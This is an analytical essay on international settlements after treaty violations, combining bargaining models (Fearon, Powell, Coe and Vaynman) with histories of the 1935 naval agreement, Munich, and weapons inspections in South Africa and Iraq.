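Concessions are also thought to be dangerous because they reveal weakness. Pericles warned the Athenians that giving in would immediately bring a greater demand. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) tests this idea in a model where power does not shift. One state makes a demand without knowing how much the other would lose by fighting. If the other accepts, the first may go back on the deal and ask for more. Suppose each would win a war with probability 0.5, and fighting would lose the second state either 0.1 or 0.3. If the larger loss is likely enough, the first state demands 0.8 of what is in dispute. Only an opponent facing the larger loss accepts, and 0.8 is already the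 most it would give up. Acceptance reveals weakness, but the first state has nothing to gain by asking for more. In this model at least, yielding is safe when it shows only a reluctance to fight. The result does not extend to concessions that give up the means to fight, because those shift power.

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin find that when neither side can commit itself, a continuous stream of transfers appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum. Suppose a threatened state would give up 30 points to avoid a war. If it hands them all over at once, the aggressor can keep them and threaten it again. If it gives 3 points a round, which is also worth 30 at a discount factor δ of 0.9, an aggressor that attacks after the first transfer forfeits future transfers worth 27. Schwarz and Sonin show that a stream can keep the peace even if the transfers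 themselves shift the balance of power, as long as both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. If they are risk-averse, there may be no agreement that both would keep.

By the same logic, a settlement can release a defector's gains in instalments, so that the defector always has something left to lose. Blackmailers can use this logic too. According to Schwarz and Sonin, an aggressor can extract a steady income by taking visible steps that might lead to war, even if carrying out the threat would hurt both sides.

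### Why some wars cannot end yet

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that fighting itself can solve the commitment problem, because it uses up what a treacherous side could hope to win. This would explain how a war that began because neither side could trust the other to keep a peace can end before one of them is destroyed. They count 67 interstate wars out of 104 between 1816 and 1991 that ended short of total victory.

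In one numerical example, two players with 30 units of resources each fight over a prize worth 12. Each player loses 1 unit in every battle, and each battle has an 18 percent chance of making one side collapse, in which case the other takes everything. The players normally share this risk equally, but if one attacks after the other has stood down, the side that stood down bears all of it.

Peace will hold only if the attacker would lose more in the fighting that follows a surprise attack than it could hope to gain. The players can credibly threaten to fight only until their next opportunity to settle, since both would prefer to make peace as soon as they can. A threat to fight to the bitter end might be enough to keep the peace, but for this reason it is not credible. Farrell and Maskin raised the same objection to grim trigger, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev use their test.

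The two players fight twelve battles and make peace in period 13, if neither has collapsed by then. In period 12 an equal division would give each player 25 units, but a surprise attack is worth about 28.3, because the attacker risks only one battle before peace becomes possible again. In period 13 an equal division is worth 24 and a surprise attack 23.97. The resources at stake have barely changed, but the next opportunity to settle is now seven periods away, in period 20, so a surprise attack would mean a longer war. Later opportunities come in periods 24, 27 and 29.

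In this example, the chance that both players survive twelve battles is only about 9 percent. If they do, they will have destroyed 24 units between them in a dispute over 12, and each will have 24 left. Either player could have kept 30 by conceding the prize at the start.

The precise timing depends on the players being evenly matched, knowing each other's costs and receiving no outside help. An ally that replaced one side's losses would keep the stakes high and could delay the settlement. Still, the model gives a reason why a government's offer might fail at first and succeed months later on the same terms, even though neither side has become more trustworthy.

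### The naval agreement of 1935

Britain made two settlements with Germany in the 1930s that let Germany keep gains it had made by breaking or threatening to break the existing order. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small fleet and banned it from having submarines. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The limit for submarines was 45 percent, which Germany could raise to parity after giving notice. Germany commissioned its first new submarine eleven days later, so it must have started building before the agreement allowed it to.

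Germany kept the ships it had begun and acquired a legal right to build many more. The deal rewarded the violation. Britain made it without France, which was also a party to the treaty Germany had broken. Other governments could see that a violator might gain by negotiating with its victims one at a time.

British inspectors had no right to enter German shipyards. Under a further agreement in 1937, the two governments exchanged details of the warships they planned to build, and Germany reported the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, when it displaced more than 41,000. Britain had its own intelligence, but no agreed way of checking the figure.

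As the theory recommends, the agreement let the defector keep its gains but capped them. However, it did not cover land and air forces, where Germany's power was growing fastest, so Germany could have complied fully and still overturned the balance of power in Europe. In December 1938 Germany announced that it would build up to parity in submarines. On 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence, Hitler renounced the whole agreement.

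### Munich, 1938

At Munich on 30 September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland, the border region where most of Czechoslovakia's German speakers lived. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks. The region contained most of the country's fortifications against Germany, and the agreement required the Czechs to leave existing installations intact.

An international commission supervised the transfer and drew the new border. It was also supposed to organize plebiscites in disputed areas, but these never took place. The commission could check that the Czechs withdrew on schedule, but nobody was assigned to check whether Germany was preparing to go further. Britain and France offered to guarantee the new border, and Germany and Italy promised to join them later but never did. On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague without a battle. Slovakia had declared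 independence the day before, under German pressure, and the British government held that the state it had offered to protect no longer existed. Germany acquired the Czech army's weapons and the Škoda arms works, and used Czech tanks in the invasion of France the following year.

Powell gives Czechoslovakia at Munich as an example of bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power. Losing the border fortifications was the kind of sudden shift in power that should make a threatened state fight, and the two-period example suggests why the Czechs did not. Suppose Germany's chance of winning (p1) had been 0.4 if France and Britain fought beside the Czechs. Giving up the border would then have been worse than war if it raised Germany's chance in a later war (p2) above 0.8. But France and Britain had made clear they would not fight for the Sudetenland, and if Germany already had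 a better than even chance against the Czechs alone, the Czechs had no reason to fight early. These probabilities are invented, but they show how losing an ally can make a state accept terms that leave it defenceless.

Britain did not see itself as the weakening side. In March 1938 its chiefs of staff had advised that Britain and its possible allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia. In September General Hastings Ismay, a senior defence official, argued that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months, when its air defences would be stronger. Historians still argue over which side gained more from the extra year. Britain's view is a problem for the theory, which assumes that both sides agree about which is growing stronger.

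### Hitler's aims

Many historians would say that shifting power is irrelevant here, because Hitler wanted land in eastern Europe and would have broken any settlement that kept it from him. The end of the naval agreement supports this view. Germany was still below the 35 percent limit when Hitler renounced the agreement, so he was not responding to any new superiority at sea. He had already approved plans in January 1939 for a fleet that would eventually have far exceeded the limit.

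Powell's account of British policy also supports this view. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office thought further German expansion eastwards was possible but not certain. The concessions that followed tested this, because a Germany with limited aims would eventually have been satisfied. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly sure that concessions would not satisfy it. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that the two governments would probably have fought even if each had known exactly what the other wanted.

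Hitler may also have misjudged Britain, expecting it to give way over Poland as it had over Czechoslovakia. Powell accepts that this could explain much of what happened in 1939. He finds it harder to believe that Hitler was still misjudging Britain in the summer of 1940, when Britain was already at war and Germany launched an all-out air offensive against it.

Hitler's aims can explain why he wanted to expand, but an expected shift in the balance of power can explain why he was in a hurry. According to notes by his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, he told his military chiefs in November 1937 that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would then erode its lead. Historians disagree about how firm a plan this was, but it is how a leader reasons when he expects his state to grow weaker relative to its rivals.

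The British could not be certain of those aims in September 1938, and Hitler gave up nothing by signing a declaration that the two peoples wished never to fight again. Terms that handed over the Czech fortifications were therefore a poor choice. The added strength would tempt Germany to ask for more even if its aims were limited, and would make the next conquest easier if they were not. When Hitler renounced the naval agreement, Britain still had a far larger navy and could build more ships, whereas the Czechs could not get their fortifications back.

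## What must be verified after an earlier violation?

After a violation, inspectors have to establish what the violator gained, whether the forbidden activity has stopped, and whether the violator's baseline declaration is complete. A baseline declaration is a party's opening statement of everything it holds that the settlement covers. The farm with the hidden pipe might declare one pipe, two pumps and a tank. Its neighbour can use the last harvest to estimate how much water the farm took, and a seal on the pipe will show whether anyone uses it again, but the farm may have a second pipe that it did not declare.

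A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places and counting what is there. Completeness is the hardest part of a settlement to verify, because it depends on places that are not on the list. Inspectors can disprove it by finding a single undeclared item, but they can't prove it by searching buildings and finding nothing. Governments largely take completeness on trust when a party has a clean record, but they have little reason to do so when it has already hidden something.

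### How much a clean inspection proves

Suppose inspections detect 80 percent of hidden stocks and never raise a false alarm. Other governments think there is a 10 percent chance that a party with a good record has a hidden stock. Of 1,000 such parties, 100 would have one, and inspectors would miss 20 of those. They would also find nothing at the 900 honest parties. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden stock is therefore 20 in 920, or about 2 percent.

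If the party has cheated before, the initial chance that it is hiding a stock might be 50 percent. In 1,000 such cases, inspectors who find 80 percent of hidden stocks would miss 100 of the 500 that exist. They would also find nothing in the 500 honest cases, so after a clean result the chance of a hidden stock would still be 100 in 600, or about 17 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent would require inspections that find a hidden stock about 98 percent of the time.

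If a stock could be at any of 50 sites with equal probability, inspectors who visit 40 of them have an 80 percent chance of finding it. To reach 98 percent, they must visit 49. These figures assume that the inspectors know about every site. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a cheat would use a site unknown to them, visiting all 50 known sites would still leave suspicion of the former violator at 9 percent, and repeat visits would not lower it.

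The starting figure of 50 percent is a matter of opinion. Two governments that began with different levels of trust in the inspected party can draw different conclusions from the same clean report. They will also disagree about ambiguous evidence. If a cheat is twice as likely as an honest party to make a suspicious purchase, seeing that purchase moves a government that put the chance of cheating at 10 percent up to 18 percent, and one that put it at 50 percent up to 67 percent.

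### What each tool can show

No single tool answers every question about a violator, so inspectors use several and compare the results.

| Tool | What it can show | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the party admits to holding, and a statement that later evidence can contradict | Omissions |
| Production records | When a plant ran and how much it could have made | Destroyed or forged records |
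| Material accounting | Whether the material that entered a plant matches what came out | Small diversions within the margin of error |
| Short-notice and challenge inspections | What a site holds now | Delay at the gate, or a stock that moves |
| Environmental samples | Traces of material that people handled at a site, sometimes years earlier | Unknown sites, and innocent contamination |
| Satellites | Construction, large objects and activity in the open | Work indoors, underground or at night |
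| Interviews and informants | Purposes, plans and unknown sites | Fear, coaching and invention |

A challenge inspection is one that a party to an agreement can demand at a place it chooses. Inspectors need this right to test completeness, but states rarely like to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, can in theory call a "special inspection" of a suspicious site. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the agency has forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. Kelley, who was an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, counts only two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Demanding a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, so the agency prefers an informal "transparency visit", which both sides can describe as voluntary.

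Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to ask questions and visit sites. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, says governments adopted it to help detect covert programmes. He adds that proposals to make it a legal standard have stalled because states without nuclear weapons will not support new duties until the nuclear powers disarm further. A settlement with a violator therefore has to spell out any stronger rights of access. Kelley warns that inspectors struggle to recover rights they have given away.

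Informants matter most when a violator has hidden whole sites, since only the people who worked there may know the sites exist. Those people risk prison or worse if they talk, and the government may be able to punish their families. When the United Nations Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in 2002, it gave them the right to interview scientists abroad and to take the scientists' families out of the country too. But an informant may lie or repeat a rumour in return for asylum or money, so inspectors still need physical evidence.

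Without inspections, the other parties may depend almost entirely on informants. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no other government had a right to enter the laboratory. Western governments learned much of what they knew from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits. The visits soon stopped. Foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories and could not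 establish what had happened to the programme's stocks or whether all the work had ended.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Kelley stresses that the country had broken no agreement, because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them. Inspectors still had to confirm, as they would after a violation, that a government that had run a secret weapons programme had now declared everything.

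According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six devices and made the uranium core of a seventh when it stopped production in November 1989. Over the next two years its engineers took the weapons apart and melted down their highly enriched uranium. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. In October it declared its stock of this uranium to the IAEA but did not say that the material had come from bombs. Inspectors checked that inventory for well over a year before the government told them about the weapons.

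To test whether the declared stock was complete, inspectors had to work out how much the enrichment plant could have produced. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in a small amount of product and leaves a large amount of waste, known as tails, with a lower concentration. In principle, inspectors can add up the uranium-235 in the product and the tails and compare the total with the amount fed into the plant.

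A small error in measuring the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment, can hide enough uranium-235 for a nuclear weapon. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and made 300 kilograms of product at 90 percent uranium-235. The remaining 99.7 tonnes should contain 441 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.442 percent. If inspectors misjudge that percentage by 0.025 percentage points, their estimate will be off by about 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a weapon when it is in highly enriched form.

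In 1992 the IAEA calculated balances of this kind for South Africa and found apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an interview for a training series by the American national laboratory PNNL, one participant recalled that the work was difficult because almost all the material was in the tails, which the South Africans had considered worthless and hauled away.

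However, the plant's operators had kept detailed records for 15 years, apparently against their own rules. The inspectors examined thousands of these records, which showed when the plant had run, when it had shut down, and how chemical losses had reduced its output. They also sent small samples of the documents to laboratories in several countries for dating. Participants told PNNL that the laboratories all confirmed the dates. By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared stock of highly enriched uranium. This ruled out a large hidden stock, but no such reconstruction can account for every kilogram.

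The evidence about the weapons themselves was thinner. The government had finished destroying most of the technical documents the day before de Klerk's announcement. Inspectors found that serial numbers on surviving parts matched logbooks kept during the weapons' construction. But there were no records of the dismantling of the first device, which the South Africans had built for a demonstration test, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments. Environmental samples from one firing site unexpectedly contained highly enriched uranium. Kelley reports that inspectors traced it to a workshop where highly enriched uranium had contaminated the uranium used in experiments.

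The IAEA also had to decide when something counted as destroyed. It asked that restoring a component be neither faster nor cheaper than designing or building a new one. To meet the same standard, workers filled two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and reinforced concrete while inspectors watched.

South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see. It would not discuss its foreign suppliers or the military systems that could have delivered the bombs, but Kelley does not think this prevented a sound conclusion. He estimates that the field investigation of the weapons took only about 30 person-days, although work on the uranium took hundreds. Inspectors were still analysing contaminated waste in 2012. South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection, but other governments trusted Libya less and pressed it to give up even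 a single cylinder of uranium gas.

Tazaki, Kimura and colleagues, in *Research on Factor Analysis and Technical Process for Achieving Denuclearization*, recommend that inspectors be present while a state dismantles its weapons and that an Additional Protocol be in force before verification begins. South Africa's cooperation made up for the missing evidence because few governments still suspected it of wanting the bomb. In Iraq, the destruction of evidence had far worse consequences.

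### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and violated it. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA had the right to go anywhere and question anyone. Kelley describes the arrangement as one of the most intrusive ever forced on a defeated state.

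Iraq's first declarations covered only some of its chemical weapons and missiles. It denied having a biological weapons programme and hid its work on enriching uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks removing huge magnets from an enrichment project while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the project the following month. The inspectors also learned that earlier safeguards had missed the production of uranium concentrate at a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim. Kelley says the United States had known about this production but the IAEA had not.

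That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons and kept few records that could later satisfy inspectors. This brought Iraq closer to complying with the ban but removed the best evidence that it had done so. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have thoroughly analysed it.

UNSCOM exposed part of Iraq's biological programme through material accounting. It discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons, but denied having filled any weapons with them.

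In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq quickly admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to build a nuclear weapon. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found boxes holding hundreds of thousands of pages. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the discovery of the remaining nuclear and biological work to this chance defection. But inspectors were not relying on luck alone, because the missing growth medium had already forced Iraq into a partial admission.

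Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the stocks. This turned out to be largely true, but the inspectors had reason to doubt him because he had directed much of the concealment. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and was dead within days. Most potential informants must have seen from this that they could not trust such a promise.

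Iraq's admissions in 1995 made its declaration more accurate, but they also proved that its earlier declarations had been false. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. That December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which contained little new evidence about the old stocks. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document showed 6,500 fewer chemical bombs dropped in the 1980s than Iraq had declared. If the document was right, Iraq had to explain what had happened to the missing bombs.

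Nuclear inspectors had firmer results, because a nuclear programme needs large plants and leaves measurable traces. The IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. It had also concluded that aluminium tubes, which the American government believed were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets. Kelley holds that Iraq was by then cooperating extensively and that the IAEA had thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The only stocks they found were some old, abandoned chemical munitions.

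American intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, but by 2002 they were overestimating Iraq's programmes. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' belief in continuing programmes rested almost entirely on presumption. The agencies thought Iraq was so good at hiding things that a lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. If a search is just as likely to find nothing whether or not a stock exists, a clean result should not change anyone's mind. If Iraq was as skilled at hiding things as the agencies believed, no ordinary inspection could have cleared it.

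Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, according to Coe and Vaynman, who cite the Iraq Survey Group's search of the country after the invasion. An inspection could show that the weapons were gone but not that Iraq would never build more, so a settlement would have needed monitoring that continued after the inspection.

### When inspections put the inspected state at risk

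A state that isn't cheating may still refuse to give inspectors full access, because the access that lets them detect cheating can also reveal where to attack the state and how to overthrow its government. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. If monitoring reveals nothing else of military use, an agreement deters secret arming when

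δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, all of which can go to the inspected state as a reward for complying. G is how much better off that state would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The left side of the formula is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

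Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 a round and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war now would be worth 6.5 to the inspecting state and 2.5 to the inspected state, wasting 1. With the new weapon the inspected state could expect 7.5, and each attempt to build it costs 0.05. Then S is 1 and G is 5. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the inspecting state must detect at least 38 percent of attempts. If engineers from an earlier programme raise the chance of success to 20 percent, it must detect at least 93 percent. A violator that keeps its knowledge may therefore need much closer inspection, even if nobody doubts its present intentions.

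The agreement must also be safe for the inspected state, because inspectors may learn enough to make the inspecting state prefer attacking to keeping the agreement. When an attempt to build the weapon has a 10 percent chance of success, the agreement fails if inspections raise the inspecting state's expected war payoff from 6.5 to more than 7.06. When the chance is 20 percent, the limit is only 6.56. A state that could rearm quickly must receive more to stay in the agreement, which leaves the inspecting state with less to lose by attacking. The former violator must therefore accept closer inspection even though it can safely reveal less.

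Iraq had good reason to fear inspections. The United States was covertly supporting Saddam's opponents to bring him down. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

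Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have had no grounds for keeping inspectors out of any site, and the war would not have happened. This argument is more convincing for the years after 1995 than for those before, when Iraq also had programmes and documents to hide. The officials who later misread Iraq's obstruction took it as a sign of hidden programmes, as it had been a few years earlier.

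Democracies face this trade-off too. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty believed it could count foreign battleships without inspectors but could not detect a small excess in their weight, as Germany later demonstrated with the *Bismarck*. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because its leaders feared that inspectors would reveal how few supplies it had, and so how little its promise to defend France was worth.

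The security risk of inspections depends partly on what else is at a site. Verifying a ban on producing material for bombs requires access to a few large plants, many of which are civilian. Verifying a ban on assembling bombs from material a state already holds might require searches of many military bases, where inspectors would see much that had nothing to do with the ban. A settlement that limits production is therefore easier to verify safely than one that lets the violator keep the material and forbids only assembly.

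Technical measures can also limit what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept the same access to its own. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for less access. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, without needing to look inside or learn the missiles' technical details. Coe and Vaynman note that Moscow could still have hidden some violations, but Washington judged the access good enough. Other states might not accept that risk with a former violator.

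Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was meant to be independent of any one government, but the CIA's use of its inspections undermined that independence. The problem is hard to avoid because international bodies often lack the experts they need. Kelley says the IAEA relied heavily in Iraq on specialists from member states, since it had few people who understood weapon design. The states best able to supply such specialists may be the ones the inspected government fears most.

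### Wars over suspected programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show how doubts about a weapons programme can lead to war with a state that has none. If everyone could see a state begin to arm, the threat of preventive war would deter it and peace would hold. When a programme can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once it has them. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The political scientist David Lake, writing for the blog Duck of Minerva, considers the model's main innovation to be the delay between investing in weapons and benefiting from them. During that delay, a preventive war can still succeed.

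Suppose a state would lose 100 if it faced an armed opponent, and 15 if it fought a preventive war that removed the danger. The state does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 15 percent. After the clean inspection described earlier, that chance is 2 percent for the party with a good record, so the state does not attack. For the former violator it is still 17 percent, so the state attacks, even though there is a five-in-six chance that no hidden programme exists.

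The target's behaviour also depends on what it expects its rival to do. It has reason to arm in secret if the rival will never attack without proof, and it gains nothing by abstaining if the rival will attack whatever the inspectors find. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target may therefore sometimes arm, and the rival may sometimes attack on suspicion alone. They conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming. In the example, a war that prevented a loss of 150 for the same cost would be worth starting at a suspicion of only 10 percent, and nine in ten wars started at that level of suspicion would hit a state that was not arming.

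In the model, assurance, a credible promise not to punish a party that complies, is as necessary as detection. Iraq had little such assurance. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam from power. Iraqi leaders could therefore reasonably doubt that even a perfect inspection report would end the sanctions or American support for removing Saddam.

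Uncertainty may not fully explain the Iraq War. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace can cost both sides more than war, and attributes this war to the costs of arming. On that account, better inspections would have helped only if they had also made it cheaper to keep Iraq disarmed.

Coe and Vaynman dispute Debs and Monteiro's view that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no programme. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group concluded that it had none, at modest cost and even during an insurgency. But the group worked in an occupied country, where it could question captured officials and search the palaces without Saddam's permission. Its success shows that the evidence existed. To provide the same evidence before the war, Saddam would have had to give that access to inspectors who he believed, with some reason, were helping his enemies.

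## Who punishes a second violation?

A proven second violation can go unpunished, because most settlements leave the injured party to decide whether punishing it is worthwhile. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?". Governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé asked what the other parties would do if they detected one. He argued that a government would cheat despite a high chance of detection if it thought it could discourage, evade or absorb the response (recounted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

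### How much detection is enough

Suppose a party gains g points if it cheats undetected and loses L points if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL, so the threat of punishment deters it only if p exceeds g/(g + L). If g is 10 and L is 30, inspectors must detect more than 25 percent of violations. If the party kept weapons from its first violation that make it harder to punish, and L therefore falls to 5, inspectors must detect more than two-thirds.

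Verification and enforcement can therefore partly replace each other. A penalty of just over 10 is enough if inspectors detect half of all violations, but it must exceed 90 if they detect only a tenth. Heavy penalties are dangerous, though, when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest party 5 percent of the time and the penalty is 90, that party loses 4.5 points on average, which may be more than the settlement is worth to it.

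Light penalties have the opposite problem. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguishes military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. If the injured country only resumes the tests that a treaty banned, L is close to zero, so the cheater risks almost nothing for the chance of an undetected gain. He therefore thought that deterrence required punitive measures, but Roberts notes that Iklé expected these to force the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

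The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an example of a response to a violation that only restores the freedom each side had before the agreement. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, which Russia denied. After years of fruitless talks, the United States left the treaty in 2019. Both countries were then free to build such missiles, and Russia kept the one it had.

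The cheater must also consider the chance that nobody will respond. Suppose it loses 30 points if the others punish it after detection, but keeps its 10 points if they do not. If they punish half of the violations they detect, it loses an average of 10 points when detected, so inspectors must detect at least half of all violations to deter cheating. If they punish only a quarter, its average loss when detected is zero, and if they punish fewer, it gains from cheating even when detection is certain.

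The United Nations Security Council imposed no penalty on Syria when investigators found that it had used chemical weapons after agreeing to give them up. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under an agreement between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Council resolved to impose measures if Syria did not comply. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and that October international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the finding and vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase soon after the attack, but it acted on its own and not under the settlement.

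### Patience and hard bargaining

Punishment also takes time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, uses a single delay, Δ, for the time that the other side needs to detect a breach and respond to it. A party will keep a deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Here z is what the party gets from the deal each year, a is what it gets each year by cheating while the other side complies, c is what it loses each year if cooperation ends, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future.

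If z is 0.5, a is 2, c is 0.5 and r is 10 percent a year, the party complies as long as the delay is under about 5.1 years. If an asset from its first violation doubles a to 4, the limit falls to 2.5 years. An enforcer who spends three years debating the evidence would then be too slow, even if inspectors found the breach on the first day.

Retained gains can also force the other side to offer better terms, so a settlement may have to reward the defector in order to hold. With a at 2 and c at 0.5, a party that gets 0.2 from the deal will comply if the delay is under 3.3 years. If its retained gains let it do without cooperation altogether, c is zero, and it needs 0.56 from the deal to comply under the same condition.

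A more patient party has a lower r, so it will keep a deal despite a longer delay. But patience also makes the deal harder to reach. Fearon models the negotiations as a contest in which two states prefer different versions of a deal and each waits for the other to give in. When both are patient, getting the better version is worth more relative to what they lose by waiting. In one of his examples, a state gains 1 a year by getting its preferred version, and each loses 5 a year while they have no deal. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they take up to a year to agree on average. At 2 percent, the same formula gives five years.

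The Kennedy Round of world trade talks followed this pattern. Governments made the crucial concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress was due to expire. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them. His result is less certain when negotiators can agree on intermediate terms, since bargaining theory then allows both quick agreement and long delay. In his model, states also agree sooner when the benefits will be short-lived.

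### Does good compliance make punishment unnecessary?

Some scholars of international law think punishment matters much less than these models imply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the early 1990s that governments usually comply with treaties even though penalties are rare. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of means, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They preferred consultation and technical help to sanctions, which they considered costly and likely to damage future cooperation.

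Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign, so a government with a perfect compliance record may have promised only what it would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as the size of the change it requires.

The main example is a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.95, even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of at most about 37 percent.

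Several arms treaties were shallow in this sense. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what each side had or was already building. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made real cuts with no special provision for punishment, which seems to support the Chayeses. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but point out that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can know how many weapons Moscow would have built without the treaties. They find better evidence in trade, where governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper commitments.

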